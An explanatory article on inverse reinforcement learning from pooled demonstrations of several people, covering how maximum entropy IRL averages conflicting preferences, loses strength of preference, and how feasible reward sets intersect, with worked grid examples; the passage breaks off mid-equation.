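# Inverse reinforcement learning from the pooled demonstrations of several people

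## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what changes when several people demonstrate?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring a reward function, a numerical description of what someone is trying to achieve, from a record of what they did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. IRL is useful because people often find it easier to perform a task than to specify it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as an example. A driver trades off speed, following distance, lane choice and distance from pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but doubted that they could write down the right weights for these factors.

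Most of the theory assumes a single expert, but many datasets record the behaviour of several people. A demonstrator is a person (or simulated agent) whose trajectories the learner observes, and a trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one attempt at the task. Pooled demonstrations are trajectories from several demonstrators, merged into one dataset ignoring who produced each one. An algorithm built for one expert will still run on such a dataset and return a reward, but it is much less clear whose reward that is.

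### The decision problem

The standard framework is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor and a reward function. IRL starts with all of these except the reward function.

A walker starts in the bottom-left cell of a grid with two rows and three columns. The goal is the bottom-right cell, and the walker stays there after reaching it. The bottom-middle cell is grass, and the top row is pavement. At each step the walker moves up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves the walker in place. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ, here 0.9, lies between 0 and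 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, defines it as (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), where the factor (1 − γ) makes the frequencies sum to 1. For a walker who crosses the grass, the first move accounts for 0.1 of this total, the move out of the grass for 0.09, and time at the goal for the remaining 0.81.

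Most of the algorithms also assume a linear reward, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of known features of the state and w is a list of unknown weights. The grid needs two features, one equal to 1 on the grass and one equal to 1 at the goal. The feature expectations of a policy π are the expected discounted sums of the features under that policy, μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]. The policy's expected return is w · μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected return whatever the weights.

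Suppose the goal is worth 1 per step to both Ana and Ben, but Ana gives the grass a weight of −1 and Ben gives it a weight of −3.

| Route | Grass feature | Goal feature | Return for Ana | Return for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the grass (2 moves) | 0.9 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Along the pavement (4 moves) | 0 | 6.561 | 6.561 | 6.561 |

Ana does best to cross and Ben to go round. The two routes tie at a grass weight of −1.71.

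### The inverse problem

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They considered the case where the learner is given the expert's whole policy and the more realistic case where it has only a finite set of trajectories.

Suppose the expert's policy is known and the reward depends only on the state. Under any reward that explains the policy, the expert's action in every state leads, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this condition from the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the reward there and the discounted value of what follows. The reward in the current state is the same whichever action the expert takes,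 so it drops out of the comparison between actions. The values are linear in the reward, so the condition is a list of linear inequalities.

Many rewards satisfy them, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour optimal. In the grid, one trip across the grass is consistent with any grass weight from −1.71 to 0, even after fixing the goal weight at 1. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and proposed choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from its alternatives. This heuristic gives the learner one answer, but nothing in the behaviour shows that the expert's own reward has that property.

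### Two standard algorithms

Abbeel and Ng avoided the ambiguity by looking only for a policy that performs as well as the expert's, whatever the expert's weights are. Their algorithm estimates the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging the discounted feature totals of the observed trajectories. Starting from an arbitrary policy, it repeatedly finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the optimal policy for those weights. Once the margin falls to a chosen tolerance ε, it stops and mixes the policies it has collected, drawing one at random at the start of each trajectory and following it to the end. With suitable probabilities, the feature expectations of this mixture, μ(π̃), lie within ε of μ_E. The difference in performance is then bounded by |w · μ(π̃) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε for every w of length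 at most 1, including the unknown true weights. Abbeel and Ng note that the algorithm need not recover the true reward.

Many mixtures of policies can match the same feature expectations, so matching alone doesn't determine which to choose. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) chooses the matching probability distribution over trajectories that has the highest entropy, which favours no path more than the match requires. When each action has only one possible outcome, this gives P(trajectory) = exp(return) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Trajectories with equal returns are equally probable, and each extra unit of return multiplies the probability by about 2.7. Ziebart and colleagues add up features without discounting, but the discounted returns in the table can still illustrate the rule. If only the two routes are possible, Ana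 crosses the grass on about 65% of her trips and takes the pavement on the other 35%. Learning means choosing the weights that make the observed trajectories most likely. The slope of the log-likelihood is the observed feature totals minus those the model predicts, so the search ends where the two agree. For random environments, the method also multiplies by the transition probabilities, an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on how people behave.

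Economists study the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (Russell, 1998), the abstract that first posed IRL, already cites the economists Rust and Sargent. In the economic model, people always choose the best action, but each action's payoff includes a shock that only the person choosing can see. Kang proves that when the shocks follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution and the scales match, this model gives exactly the same choice probabilities as an agent who earns a bonus for acting unpredictably, which is the form that maximum entropy IRL takes in later work. The two models therefore cannot be distinguished from recorded states and actions, however many are collected.

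### Where pooled demonstrations come from

Researchers have pooled demonstrations since the maximum entropy method was introduced. Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles, and fitted a single set of weights that they called the drivers' "collective utility function". On withheld trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicts the fastest route. They scored the withheld trips together rather than by driver, so we can't tell from these figures whether the common weights suited some drivers better than others.

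The practice has since grown much larger in scale. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL, in which Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a route preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%, but this improvement doesn't show whether the fitted function describes any particular traveller's preferences.

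Data of the same form arise when several operators steer a robot by remote control to produce training examples, or when many people write the sample answers used to fine-tune a language model. The usual formalism makes little allowance for multiple demonstrators. Kang introduces the data as a log from "one or more experts" but a page later assumes a single expert policy. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose using recorded trajectories of cars on freeway ramps to learn the preferences of "a typical driver", but there may be no such driver if cautious and aggressive drivers share the ramp.

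### Why demonstrators' trajectories differ

Chance makes even people who are alike behave differently. The environment may be random, as in a test world of Abbeel and Ng where 30% of moves fail and send the agent in a random direction. The choice itself may also look random to an observer, and the economists' shocks represent this randomness. Rawat and Rust introduce the shocks because different individuals in the same observed state typically choose differently, which a model with one optimal action per state cannot explain. They then write the probability of the data as a product over all individuals, with one set of reward parameters for everybody. This basic form of the model treats any lasting difference between people that the observed state does not capture as chance.

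Demonstrators can also differ in skill. A walker with Ana's weights may go around the grass because she has not noticed that she can cross it. Abbeel and Ng partly allow for this by assuming only that the expert tries to maximise a reward, "without necessarily succeeding". But their target is the expert's level of performance, so the target is low when the expert is clumsy. The maximum entropy model allows for mistakes by giving worse trajectories some probability, but it uses the same rule for everyone and has no separate setting for how reliably each person finds the better route.

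People may also differ in aims, as Ana and Ben do. Abbeel and Ng recorded two minutes of driving in a simulator for each of five styles. One was a "nice" style that avoided collisions above all, and another was a "nasty" style that hit as many cars as possible. Neither driver was making mistakes, given these aims. When run on each style separately, the algorithm gave collisions a weight of −0.077 for the nice driver and +0.234 for the nasty one.

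Finally, a demonstrator may act with the learner in mind. Suppose a delivery robot will use the pooled reward in a town with both small and large lawns. Ben might then walk around a small patch he would normally cross, so that the inferred grass weight falls far enough to keep the robot off the large lawns. His trajectory is no longer the best one for his own walk, because he chose it for its effect on what the robot learns.

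A trip along the pavement fits all of these explanations, and pooling removes some of the evidence that could separate them. Suppose 35 of 100 trips follow the pavement. The maximum entropy model predicts roughly this split if every walker has Ana's weights and varies by chance. The same split occurs if 65 trips come from people like Ana and 35 from people like Ben, all walking optimally. If the dataset recorded who made each trip, and each person walked several times, the two cases would look different, because each person's route would vary between trips only in the first case.

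### What the learner is after

How much the ambiguity of the reward matters depends on the goal. The goal may be only to learn a policy, a way of acting, that does as well as the demonstrators did. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is for this goal, and it holds even when the reward is ambiguous.

It may instead need one reward, usually to act in circumstances that the demonstrations did not cover. This is harder, because rewards that fit the same observed behaviour can imply different behaviour elsewhere. Ben's trips along the pavement fit grass weights of both −3 and −10. If the top row is closed, a walker with a weight of −3 should cross the grass, for a return of 5.4. With a weight of −10, crossing returns −0.9, so the walker should stay at home. A learner that had copied Ben's route perfectly would have no basis for choosing between crossing and staying at home.

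The goal may instead be to learn one reward per person. Ziebart and colleagues noted, for example, that observing a single user would allow personal route recommendations. To learn individual rewards from pooled data, the learner must either work out who produced each trajectory or group the trajectories by the aims they seem to serve.

The choice of target also determines what counts as an error. Arora and Doshi argue against comparing rewards number by number, since rescaling a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They also distrust counting the states in which two policies differ, since one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task. They recommend measuring how much value the learned policy loses under the true reward. This measure is sensible with one expert, but with two it requires deciding whose reward is the true one. A robot that crosses the grass loses nothing under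 Ana's reward and 1.161 under Ben's, while one that keeps to the pavement loses 0.639 under Ana's and nothing under Ben's.

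## What does an algorithm compute when it is given everyone's trajectories at once?

Given pooled trajectories, maximum entropy IRL fits its reward to an average, and a short derivation shows what it averages.

### The averaging equation

Suppose N people each supply one trajectory, and write f(τᵢ) for the discounted feature totals of person i's trajectory. The model gives that trajectory the probability exp(w · f(τᵢ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · f(τ)) over all possible trajectories τ. The log-likelihood of the pool, divided by N, is

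L(w) = w · f̄ − log Z(w), with f̄ = (1/N) Σᵢ f(τᵢ).

The slope of the first term is f̄. Differentiating log Z(w) gives Σ f(τ) exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w), which is the feature total the model itself expects, E_w[f(τ)]. The slope of L is therefore f̄ − E_w[f(τ)], just as with a single expert, and it vanishes when

E_w[f(τ)] = (1/N) Σᵢ f(τᵢ).

L is concave, so any weights that satisfy this equation fit the pooled demonstrations as well as possible. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) states the equation for N demonstrators who each have a private reward. The derivation does not require those rewards to agree.

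The same balance holds when actions have random outcomes, but the model of the demonstrator has to change. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows why the original approximation fails. Suppose a shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The approximation treats the demonstrator as able to choose the lucky outcome for a penalty of log 2, about 0.69 units of reward, so it can predict that people take the shortcut even when a safe path is better. Maximum causal entropy IRL, a later version, randomises only over actions. It gives action a in state s the probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where Q(s, a) is the reward plus the discounted expected V of the next state, and V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a). Gleave and Toyer prove that, given enough data, the slope of the suitably discounted likelihood is again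 the demonstrators' average feature totals minus the model's. If a neural network computes the reward, the derivatives of the reward replace the features, and they are still averaged over the demonstrators.

People who supply more trajectories therefore have more influence on the result. Suppose Ana and Ben choose between the two routes according to the model, so that Ana crosses the grass on 65% of her trips and Ben on 24% of his. With the goal weight fixed at 1, the recovered grass weight depends on how many trips each person contributes.

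| Ana's trips : Ben's trips | Pooled share crossing | Recovered grass weight | Best route under that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 34% | −2.43 | Pavement |
| 1 : 1 | 45% | −1.95 | Pavement |
| 3 : 1 | 55% | −1.48 | Grass |

Ana's own weight is −1 and Ben's is −3 in every row. In the last row, the robot crosses the grass only because Ana walked more often. An analyst could count the two equally by dividing each trajectory's weight by the number of trajectories from the same person, but this requires knowing who produced each one. In Ziebart and colleagues' taxi data, a driver with twice as many usable trips had twice the influence on the fitted weights.

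The learned weights also depend on the trajectories only through their average features. Ziebart and colleagues described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns, and trained on about 1,850 trips. Apart from where each trip began and ended, only the totals of these counts and the number of road segments affect the likelihood. Two datasets with the same endpoints and averages therefore produce the same weights, even if the people in them behave very differently.

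*Conflicting demonstrations in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Labbé, 2023), a bachelor's thesis at Delft, provides a small check on the averaging equation. Labbé fitted one maximum entropy reward to a mixture of grid-world trajectories generated under different rewards. As the equation predicts, it made no apparent difference whether the conflicting trajectories came from one agent or from two, according to Labbé's poster for the project.

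### The pooled policy in a single state

With a few coarse features, the learned policy has to match only a few averages. At the other extreme, the reward has a separate weight for every state-action pair. The feature totals are then the occupancy measure, apart from the constant factor 1 − γ, and the averaging equation becomes

ρ(s, a) = Σᵢ αᵢ ρᵢ(s, a),

where ρᵢ is person i's occupancy measure and αᵢ is that person's share of the trajectories. A single policy can always produce this average. Occupancy measures are the non-negative solutions of a set of linear equations, which say that the visits leaving a state must balance the visits arriving there. An average of solutions to linear equations is itself a solution.

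To find the policy, divide the occupancy of each action by the occupancy of the state. With dᵢ(s) for the discounted frequency with which person i visits state s,

π(a | s) = Σᵢ αᵢ dᵢ(s) πᵢ(a | s) / Σᵢ αᵢ dᵢ(s).

The pooled policy in a state is the average of the individual policies, weighted by each person's share of the visits to that state. Suppose Ana and Ben make equally many trips, and Ana passes a bench on 90% of her trips while Ben passes it on 10% of his. Ana sits down 20% of the times she passes, and Ben always does. Leaving discounting aside, the pooled policy sits down 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 100% = 28% of the time, whereas a plain average would give 60%.

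People tend to avoid places they dislike, so the pooled policy at each place is an average weighted towards the people who like it. If Ana and Ben each take their best route, only Ana ever steps on the grass, so the pooled policy there is Ana's policy.

The pooled policy need not resemble any one person's policy. Imagine a path that passes two ponds with a bridge between them. Carla always keeps to the left of both ponds, and Dev always keeps to the right. The pooled policy goes left half the time at each pond. The state on the bridge doesn't record how the walker got there, so half of the pooled policy's trips go left of one pond and right of the other, which neither Carla nor Dev has ever done.

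The uniform mixture, which picks one demonstrator's policy at random and follows it for a whole trajectory, never makes such a trip either. It has the same occupancy measure as the pooled policy, and therefore the same expected return under every reward on states and actions. The guarantees for feature matching rely on this fact. The difference between the two policies matters when the right choice at one point depends on an earlier choice. If Carla leaves her bag on the left of the first pond and collects it on the left of the second, a walker who switches sides loses the bag, and a reward that does not depend on the side taken at the first pond cannot penalise the mistake.

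### How strength of preference gets lost

The average of people's choices differs from the choice that their average reward would produce. For example, three people choose between A and B, and each chooses A with probability σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is that person's reward for A minus their reward for B. This is the maximum entropy model with two possible trajectories. The three values of x are +2, +2 and −6.

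The mean difference is (2 + 2 − 6) / 3 = −0.67, so B has the higher average reward. But the learner is given only their choices. The first two people choose A with probability 0.881 each, and the third with probability 0.0025. If they contribute equally, the pooled probability of A is (0.881 + 0.881 + 0.0025) / 3 ≈ 0.588. The recovered difference must reproduce this probability to satisfy the averaging equation, so the difference is log(0.588 / 0.412) ≈ +0.36, which favours A. The fitted model still picks B 41% of the time, but a robot that maximises the recovered reward always picks A.

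This happens because choice probabilities saturate. Someone with a difference of −2 already chooses B 88% of the time, so a stronger preference for B can add at most 12 percentage points. If the third person's difference were −60 instead of −6, the recovered difference would fall only from 0.356 to 0.352, and no preference of theirs, however strong, could make the result favour B.

When all preferences are weak, the logistic curve is almost straight over the relevant range, so pooling causes little error. Multiplying the three differences by a common factor shows how this changes as preferences get stronger.

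| Individual differences | Mean difference | Pooled probability of A | Recovered difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2, +0.2, −0.6 | −0.07 | 0.485 | −0.06 |
| +2, +2, −6 | −0.67 | 0.588 | +0.36 |
| +20, +20, −60 | −6.67 | 0.667 | +0.69 |

In the last row everybody is practically certain to choose their favourite, and pooling has become a majority vote.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) describes the same gap for people who compare the answers of language models. One choice from each of many people reveals the average of σ(βx), where β sets how consistently people choose, but the ranking Aiyer and Shao want depends on the average of x. The two averages can favor different answers, and adding more people does not fix this. Aiyer and Shao credit Gölz and colleagues (2025) with showing that one comparison per person cannot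 identify the option with the highest average utility.

Repeated choices by the same person do help, because the learner can convert each person's choice frequency into a reward difference before averaging. With few repeats, however, a person may pick A every time, which makes the estimated log-odds infinite, and clipping the estimate at a known limit biases the average. For someone who picked A in k of d choices, Aiyer and Shao instead estimate the difference as (Hₖ − H_{d−k}) / β, where Hₖ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. The expected value of this estimate is the sum of the first d terms of an infinite series for the true difference, so for utilities within known bounds the bias shrinks exponentially as d grows. The number of repeats needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility to detect, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate.

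Real data may still contain too few choices from each person. Aiyer and Shao point to an early dataset from LM Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. It has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. With pooled demonstrations, the learner cannot group choices by person.

This all assumes that one unit of reward means the same for everyone. Without that assumption, the mean of −0.67 is meaningless and gives no reason to call B the better option. Choices alone cannot establish a common scale, because they don't distinguish someone who chooses very consistently from someone who cares a great deal. Suppose the third person feels no more strongly than the others but chooses three times as consistently. On a common scale, the differences are then +2, +2 and −2, their mean is +0.67, and the pooled result favoring A is correct. Aiyer and Shao avoid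 the problem by assuming a single known β for everybody.

With more than two options, the form of the data also affects the result. Suppose half the people value A at 4, C at 3 and B at −4, and the other half value B at 4, C at 3 and A at −4. C is a compromise with an average reward of 3, while A and B each average 0. When each person demonstrates by choosing among all three, C receives 27% of the choices and A and B about 37% each, so the recovered reward ranks C last.

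Pairwise comparisons from the same people rank C first because it wins 63% of its comparisons against either rival. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows more generally that a single utility fitted to comparisons from people with hidden differences ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats another. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) presents this as the limit for unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them. Whether the sum of people's rewards is the right standard depends on the choice of welfare rule.

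### Two ways of doing the same task

People can share a goal and still reach it in different ways. Suppose an obstacle stands at position 0 on a line, and half the demonstrators pass at −1 and the other half at +1. Suppose also that the reward has two features, the position x and its square. The averages to match over the pooled demonstrations are 0 for x and 1 for x². The maximum entropy distribution with these averages is a bell curve centred on 0, so the recovered reward is −x²/2, which is highest at the obstacle, where nobody went.

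Adding a third feature that equals 1 close to the obstacle would fix this. Its observed average is 0, so fitting would give it a strongly negative weight, and the curve would split into two peaks. The averaging equation holds with or without this feature, and the problem comes from using a reward too simple to represent two separate peaks.

*Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards* (Freymuth, Becker and Neumann, 2021) describes the same failure in models whose policy can represent only one way of behaving. Such a policy, when fitted by maximum likelihood, has to give some probability to every demonstration, so it spreads over the space between them. In the paper's path-planning task, where a walker can reach the target by several efficient routes, the fitted path runs between the routes.

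Adversarial methods, by contrast, train a classifier to tell demonstrated behaviour from the learner's, and train the learner's policy to fool it. According to Freymuth and colleagues, this implicitly penalises the learner for behaviour the demonstrators never showed, but hardly penalises it for leaving out behaviour they did show. A policy limited to one mode can then settle on a single route and ignore the rest, which works until something blocks that route.

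Freymuth and colleagues propose building the reward as a sum of successive corrections, each raising the reward where the current policy misses demonstrated behaviour. They tested this on walks of five segments, learning the reward with ten-component policies and then using it to train a new policy with 25 components. The new policy found routes that the training policy had missed. A new policy trained on the reward from their adversarial baseline mostly stayed with routes already found in training. These are small simulated tasks, but they show that a single reward can accommodate several ways of acting if its form allows it.

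### Experiments on conflicting and varied demonstrations

Adversarial IRL (AIRL), which takes the reward from the classifier, has produced both averaging and selection in a student project. In *Conflict in the World of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a poster for Koev's bachelor's thesis (2024), Koev, Cavalcante Siebert and Mone trained simulated demonstrators on different rewards and gave AIRL their trajectories in varying proportions. They concluded that AIRL averaged the conflicting rewards in a spacecraft-landing game, judging by how often the learner fired its main and side engines. The counts support this only loosely, since use of the side engines rose from 14 to 48 and 54, then fell to 38, as the mixture went from 90:10 to 25:75.

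In a second game, the learner could collect gems or gold but pursued only one. The control agent scored 1.8, while the learners trained on 50:50, 40:60 and 25:75 mixtures all scored 1.0 with no variation. One run per mixture is not enough to establish when AIRL averages and when it selects, but the result of the second game fits the account Freymuth and colleagues give of adversarial methods.

Labbé ran maximum entropy IRL in grid worlds, had an agent plan with the recovered reward, and compared its trajectories with those of the original agents. Severe conflict between the demonstrators clearly harmed recovery. Easily reached goals could also crowd out harder ones, so the result did not depend only on the composition of the pool. *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, another Delft thesis, describes the reward that standard IRL recovers from calm and aggressive drivers as "an arbitrary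 average". In maximum entropy IRL, at least, the feature average that the reward must reproduce is not arbitrary, because each driver's weight is set by their number of trajectories.

The most substantial experiment tests demonstrators who share a goal but differ in style. In *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020) trained simulated agents to do a task well in different ways. They kept 20 strategies for balancing a pendulum on a cart, most of which held the cart at different angles, and two for moving a one-legged robot forward, a hop and a crawl. The true task rewards were closeness to upright and forward speed. They then used each learned reward to score new trajectories of varying quality, and correlated the scores with the true task reward.

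| Learned reward | Pendulum, 20 strategies | One-legged robot, 2 strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward from AIRL | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Shared task reward, with a separate reward per strategy | 0.998 | 0.943 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the low figures to AIRL overfitting some strategies and mixing their style into the task reward, which made it unreliable for the others. This implies that AIRL trained on all the strategies together, though they do not state this explicitly when describing the experiment. The gap is much wider with 20 strategies than with two, but the tasks also differ, so the number of strategies may not be the reason.

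Their own method models each demonstrator's reward as a common task reward plus a strategy reward. It penalises large strategy rewards so that whatever the strategies share ends up in the common reward. The method needs every trajectory to be labelled with its strategy, and pooled demonstrations do not have these labels.

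## How ambiguous is the recovered reward, and do more demonstrators help?

Many rewards can explain the behavior of a single demonstrator who always acts optimally, however long the learner observes them. For example, someone who walks from A to B may like B or dislike A (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*). More demonstrators can resolve this ambiguity if they share a reward and act in different circumstances, but the learner then has to know which demonstrator produced which data.

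### What one optimal demonstrator leaves open

Adding a constant c to the reward adds c / (1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so the best policy stays the same. Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change the best policy either. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that any constant reward, not just zero, fits all behaviour.

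Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, is a less obvious source of ambiguity. It assigns an arbitrary number v(s) to each state and adds v(s) − γE[v(s′)] to the reward for taking action a in state s, where s′ is the next state. After discounting, the first step of a trajectory gains v(s₀) − γv(s₁) on average, the second gains γv(s₁) − γ²v(s₂), and so on. When these terms are summed, they all cancel except v(s₀), which no policy can influence.

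In the grid, let v be 1 on the grass and 0 elsewhere. Ana's own reward is −1 for each step she spends on the grass. Under the shaped reward, she gets −0.9 for moving onto the grass and 0 for the next step if it takes her straight off again. Every trip from the starting cell keeps the same return, including 7.2 for a trip across the grass.

The two rewards are no longer equivalent when the environment changes. Suppose wind sometimes blows walkers off the pavement and onto the grass. Ana's own reward subtracts 1 for each of these accidents, but the shaped reward subtracts nothing, because shaping moved the penalty to the decision to step onto the grass, and the walkers made no such decision.

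In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh ask which rewards would lead to the same behaviour in every possible task. They consider rewards that depend only on the state, and define a task as an environment plus a known reward that is added to the person's. Two rewards lead to the same behaviour in all tasks only if they differ by a constant. Even rescaling the person's reward can change behaviour, because it changes how that reward trades off against the task's. A learner therefore needs to recover the reward only up to a constant, but one demonstrator in one environment leaves much more ambiguity than that.

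### The feasible set as a cone

Write the reward r and the occupancy measure ρ as lists with one entry per state-action pair. The expected return of a policy is then r · ρ / (1 − γ). Because the balance equations are linear, the occupancy measures that policies can achieve form a polytope K, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. A reward makes the observed occupancy measure ρ_E optimal exactly when

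r · (ρ − ρ_E) ≤ 0 for every ρ in K.

Geometrically, r is an arrow, and no point of K lies further in its direction than ρ_E. The set of all such arrows is called the normal cone of K at ρ_E. This is the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) defines the same set state by state. In every state the demonstrator reaches, the demonstrator's action must have the highest long-run value. The definition places no such condition on states the demonstrator never reaches, so rewards there can vary widely.

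How much we can learn about the reward depends on where ρ_E lies in K. If the demonstrator has a single best action in each state, ρ_E is at a corner, where the cone is wide and many rewards fit. On an edge between two corners, the cone is narrower because both corners must be equally good. Inside K, where every action has a positive frequency in every state, a linear function can reach its maximum only if it is constant over K. If the walker can reach every state, the only rewards with this property are those of the form v(s) − γE[v(s′)], which include the constants. These rewards are uninformative because they rank all policies equally.

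### Pooling intersects the feasible sets

Suppose several people demonstrate in one environment with the same discount factor, and person i supplies a share αᵢ > 0 of the trajectories. The pooled occupancy measure is ρ̄ = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ. For a given reward r, let M be the largest value of r · ρ on K. Then

r · ρ̄ = Σᵢ αᵢ (r · ρᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ αᵢ M = M.

If r makes the pooled behaviour optimal, the left side equals M. An average of numbers that are at most M can equal M only if each of them does, so r makes every demonstrator optimal. Conversely, a reward that makes every demonstrator optimal also makes the pooled behaviour optimal. The feasible set of the pool is therefore the intersection of the individual feasible sets, whatever the shares are. Under exact optimality, a reward is excluded if it fails to make even one demonstrator optimal, including someone who supplied only one trip in a thousand.

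With the goal weight at 1, Ana's trips fit grass weights from −1.71 to 0 and Ben's fit −1.71 or lower, so only −1.71 fits both. A third demonstrator, Emil, stays at home and collects nothing from either feature. For all three to be optimal under one reward, the trip along the pavement must also return 0. This forces the goal weight to 0, and then the grass weight too, so the only reward that fits all three is zero everywhere.

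When every state-action pair has its own reward, the demonstrators have to disagree more before the set of recovered rewards collapses. If between them they take every action in every state, ρ̄ lies inside K and only uninformative rewards remain.

A smaller feasible set is usually better in IRL because fewer wrong rewards remain. This also holds for pooled demonstrations if the demonstrators share a reward. The shared reward lies in every individual set, so it survives the intersection, while each new optimal policy can rule out some alternatives. Ana and Ben, however, have different rewards, with grass weights of −1 and −3. Pooling their demonstrations removes almost all the ambiguity, but the only grass weight left in the feasible set is −1.71, which is wrong for both of them.

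Mistakes have the same effect as disagreement. If Emil wanted to reach the goal but stayed at home because he misread the map, the intersection still contains no useful reward. Allowing each demonstrator to fall short of the optimum by a stated amount enlarges the sets and can prevent this.

### Why maximum entropy IRL always finds a reward

In the maximum causal entropy model, the choice rule becomes π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ) when a number λ, equal to 1 in the formulas so far, sets how random the choices are. Taking logarithms and substituting Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] gives

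r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observed policy determines the first term but leaves V open. Cao and colleagues prove that any function v can replace V. The resulting reward has π as its optimal policy in this model and v as its value function. The feasible set therefore consists of every reward formed by adding a shaping term to the log-policy. Kang gives a short proof that shaping has no effect on behaviour, because it changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1.

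Cao and colleagues also count the reward's remaining degrees of freedom. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent entries because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n free values, one per state. For the grid, the reward has 24 entries and the policy has 18 independent ones, leaving 6 free values. The scale of the reward is no longer ambiguous if λ is known, since doubling the reward makes people choose more consistently. If λ is unknown, doubling both λ and the reward gives the same behaviour.

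The formula works for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, even one that no real person follows. A learner can therefore insert the pooled policy and obtain a reward that explains the pool perfectly. For Carla and Dev, the pooled policy goes left half the time at each pond. If left and right are the only two actions there, the formula (with v set to zero) gives each action the reward log ½. This reward treats the two sides as equally good, though neither Carla nor Dev behaved as if they were.

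The geometry also differs from the case of exact optimality. With a common λ, each person's feasible set consists of the same shaping terms shifted by that person's own log-policy, so the sets of two people are parallel. They coincide if the two policies are the same and otherwise have no reward in common. When the policies differ, the pooled policy has its own parallel set, which contains neither person's reward. A learner with separate data for each person would find that no single reward fits both, but a learner with only the pooled policy always finds a reward that fits and gets no sign that the two people differ.

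A reward that fits the pooled data well can also fail to show how much people would lose from a wrong choice. Suppose one dataset comes from a person who has no preference between A and B and picks each half the time. A second dataset comes from two people, one who always picks A and one who always picks B, and each would lose 10 units of reward by getting the other option. Half the choices in each dataset are A, so exact optimality and maximum entropy IRL both assign A and B equal rewards. If a robot then always picks A, the indifferent person loses nothing, but one of the two people in the second dataset loses 10 units every time. The two datasets have the same distribution of choices, so no algorithm can distinguish them without knowing who made each choice.

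### A shared reward in different circumstances

In the maximum entropy model, a second person with the same reward, environment and discount factor follows the same policy as the first. Their data improves the estimate of that policy but doesn't narrow down the free function v. For that, the second person must face different transition probabilities or discount the future differently. Either difference changes the shaping terms v(s) − γE[v(s′)], so the two sets of feasible rewards are no longer parallel and their intersection can be smaller than either set.

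Cao and colleagues showed that two such demonstrators can determine the reward up to a constant if their circumstances differ enough. Their condition is hard to check in practice. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent condition on the rank of a matrix. Both demonstrators have the same reward, so for each action a

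λ log π₁ + (I − γ₁T₁)v₁ = λ log π₂ + (I − γ₂T₂)v₂,

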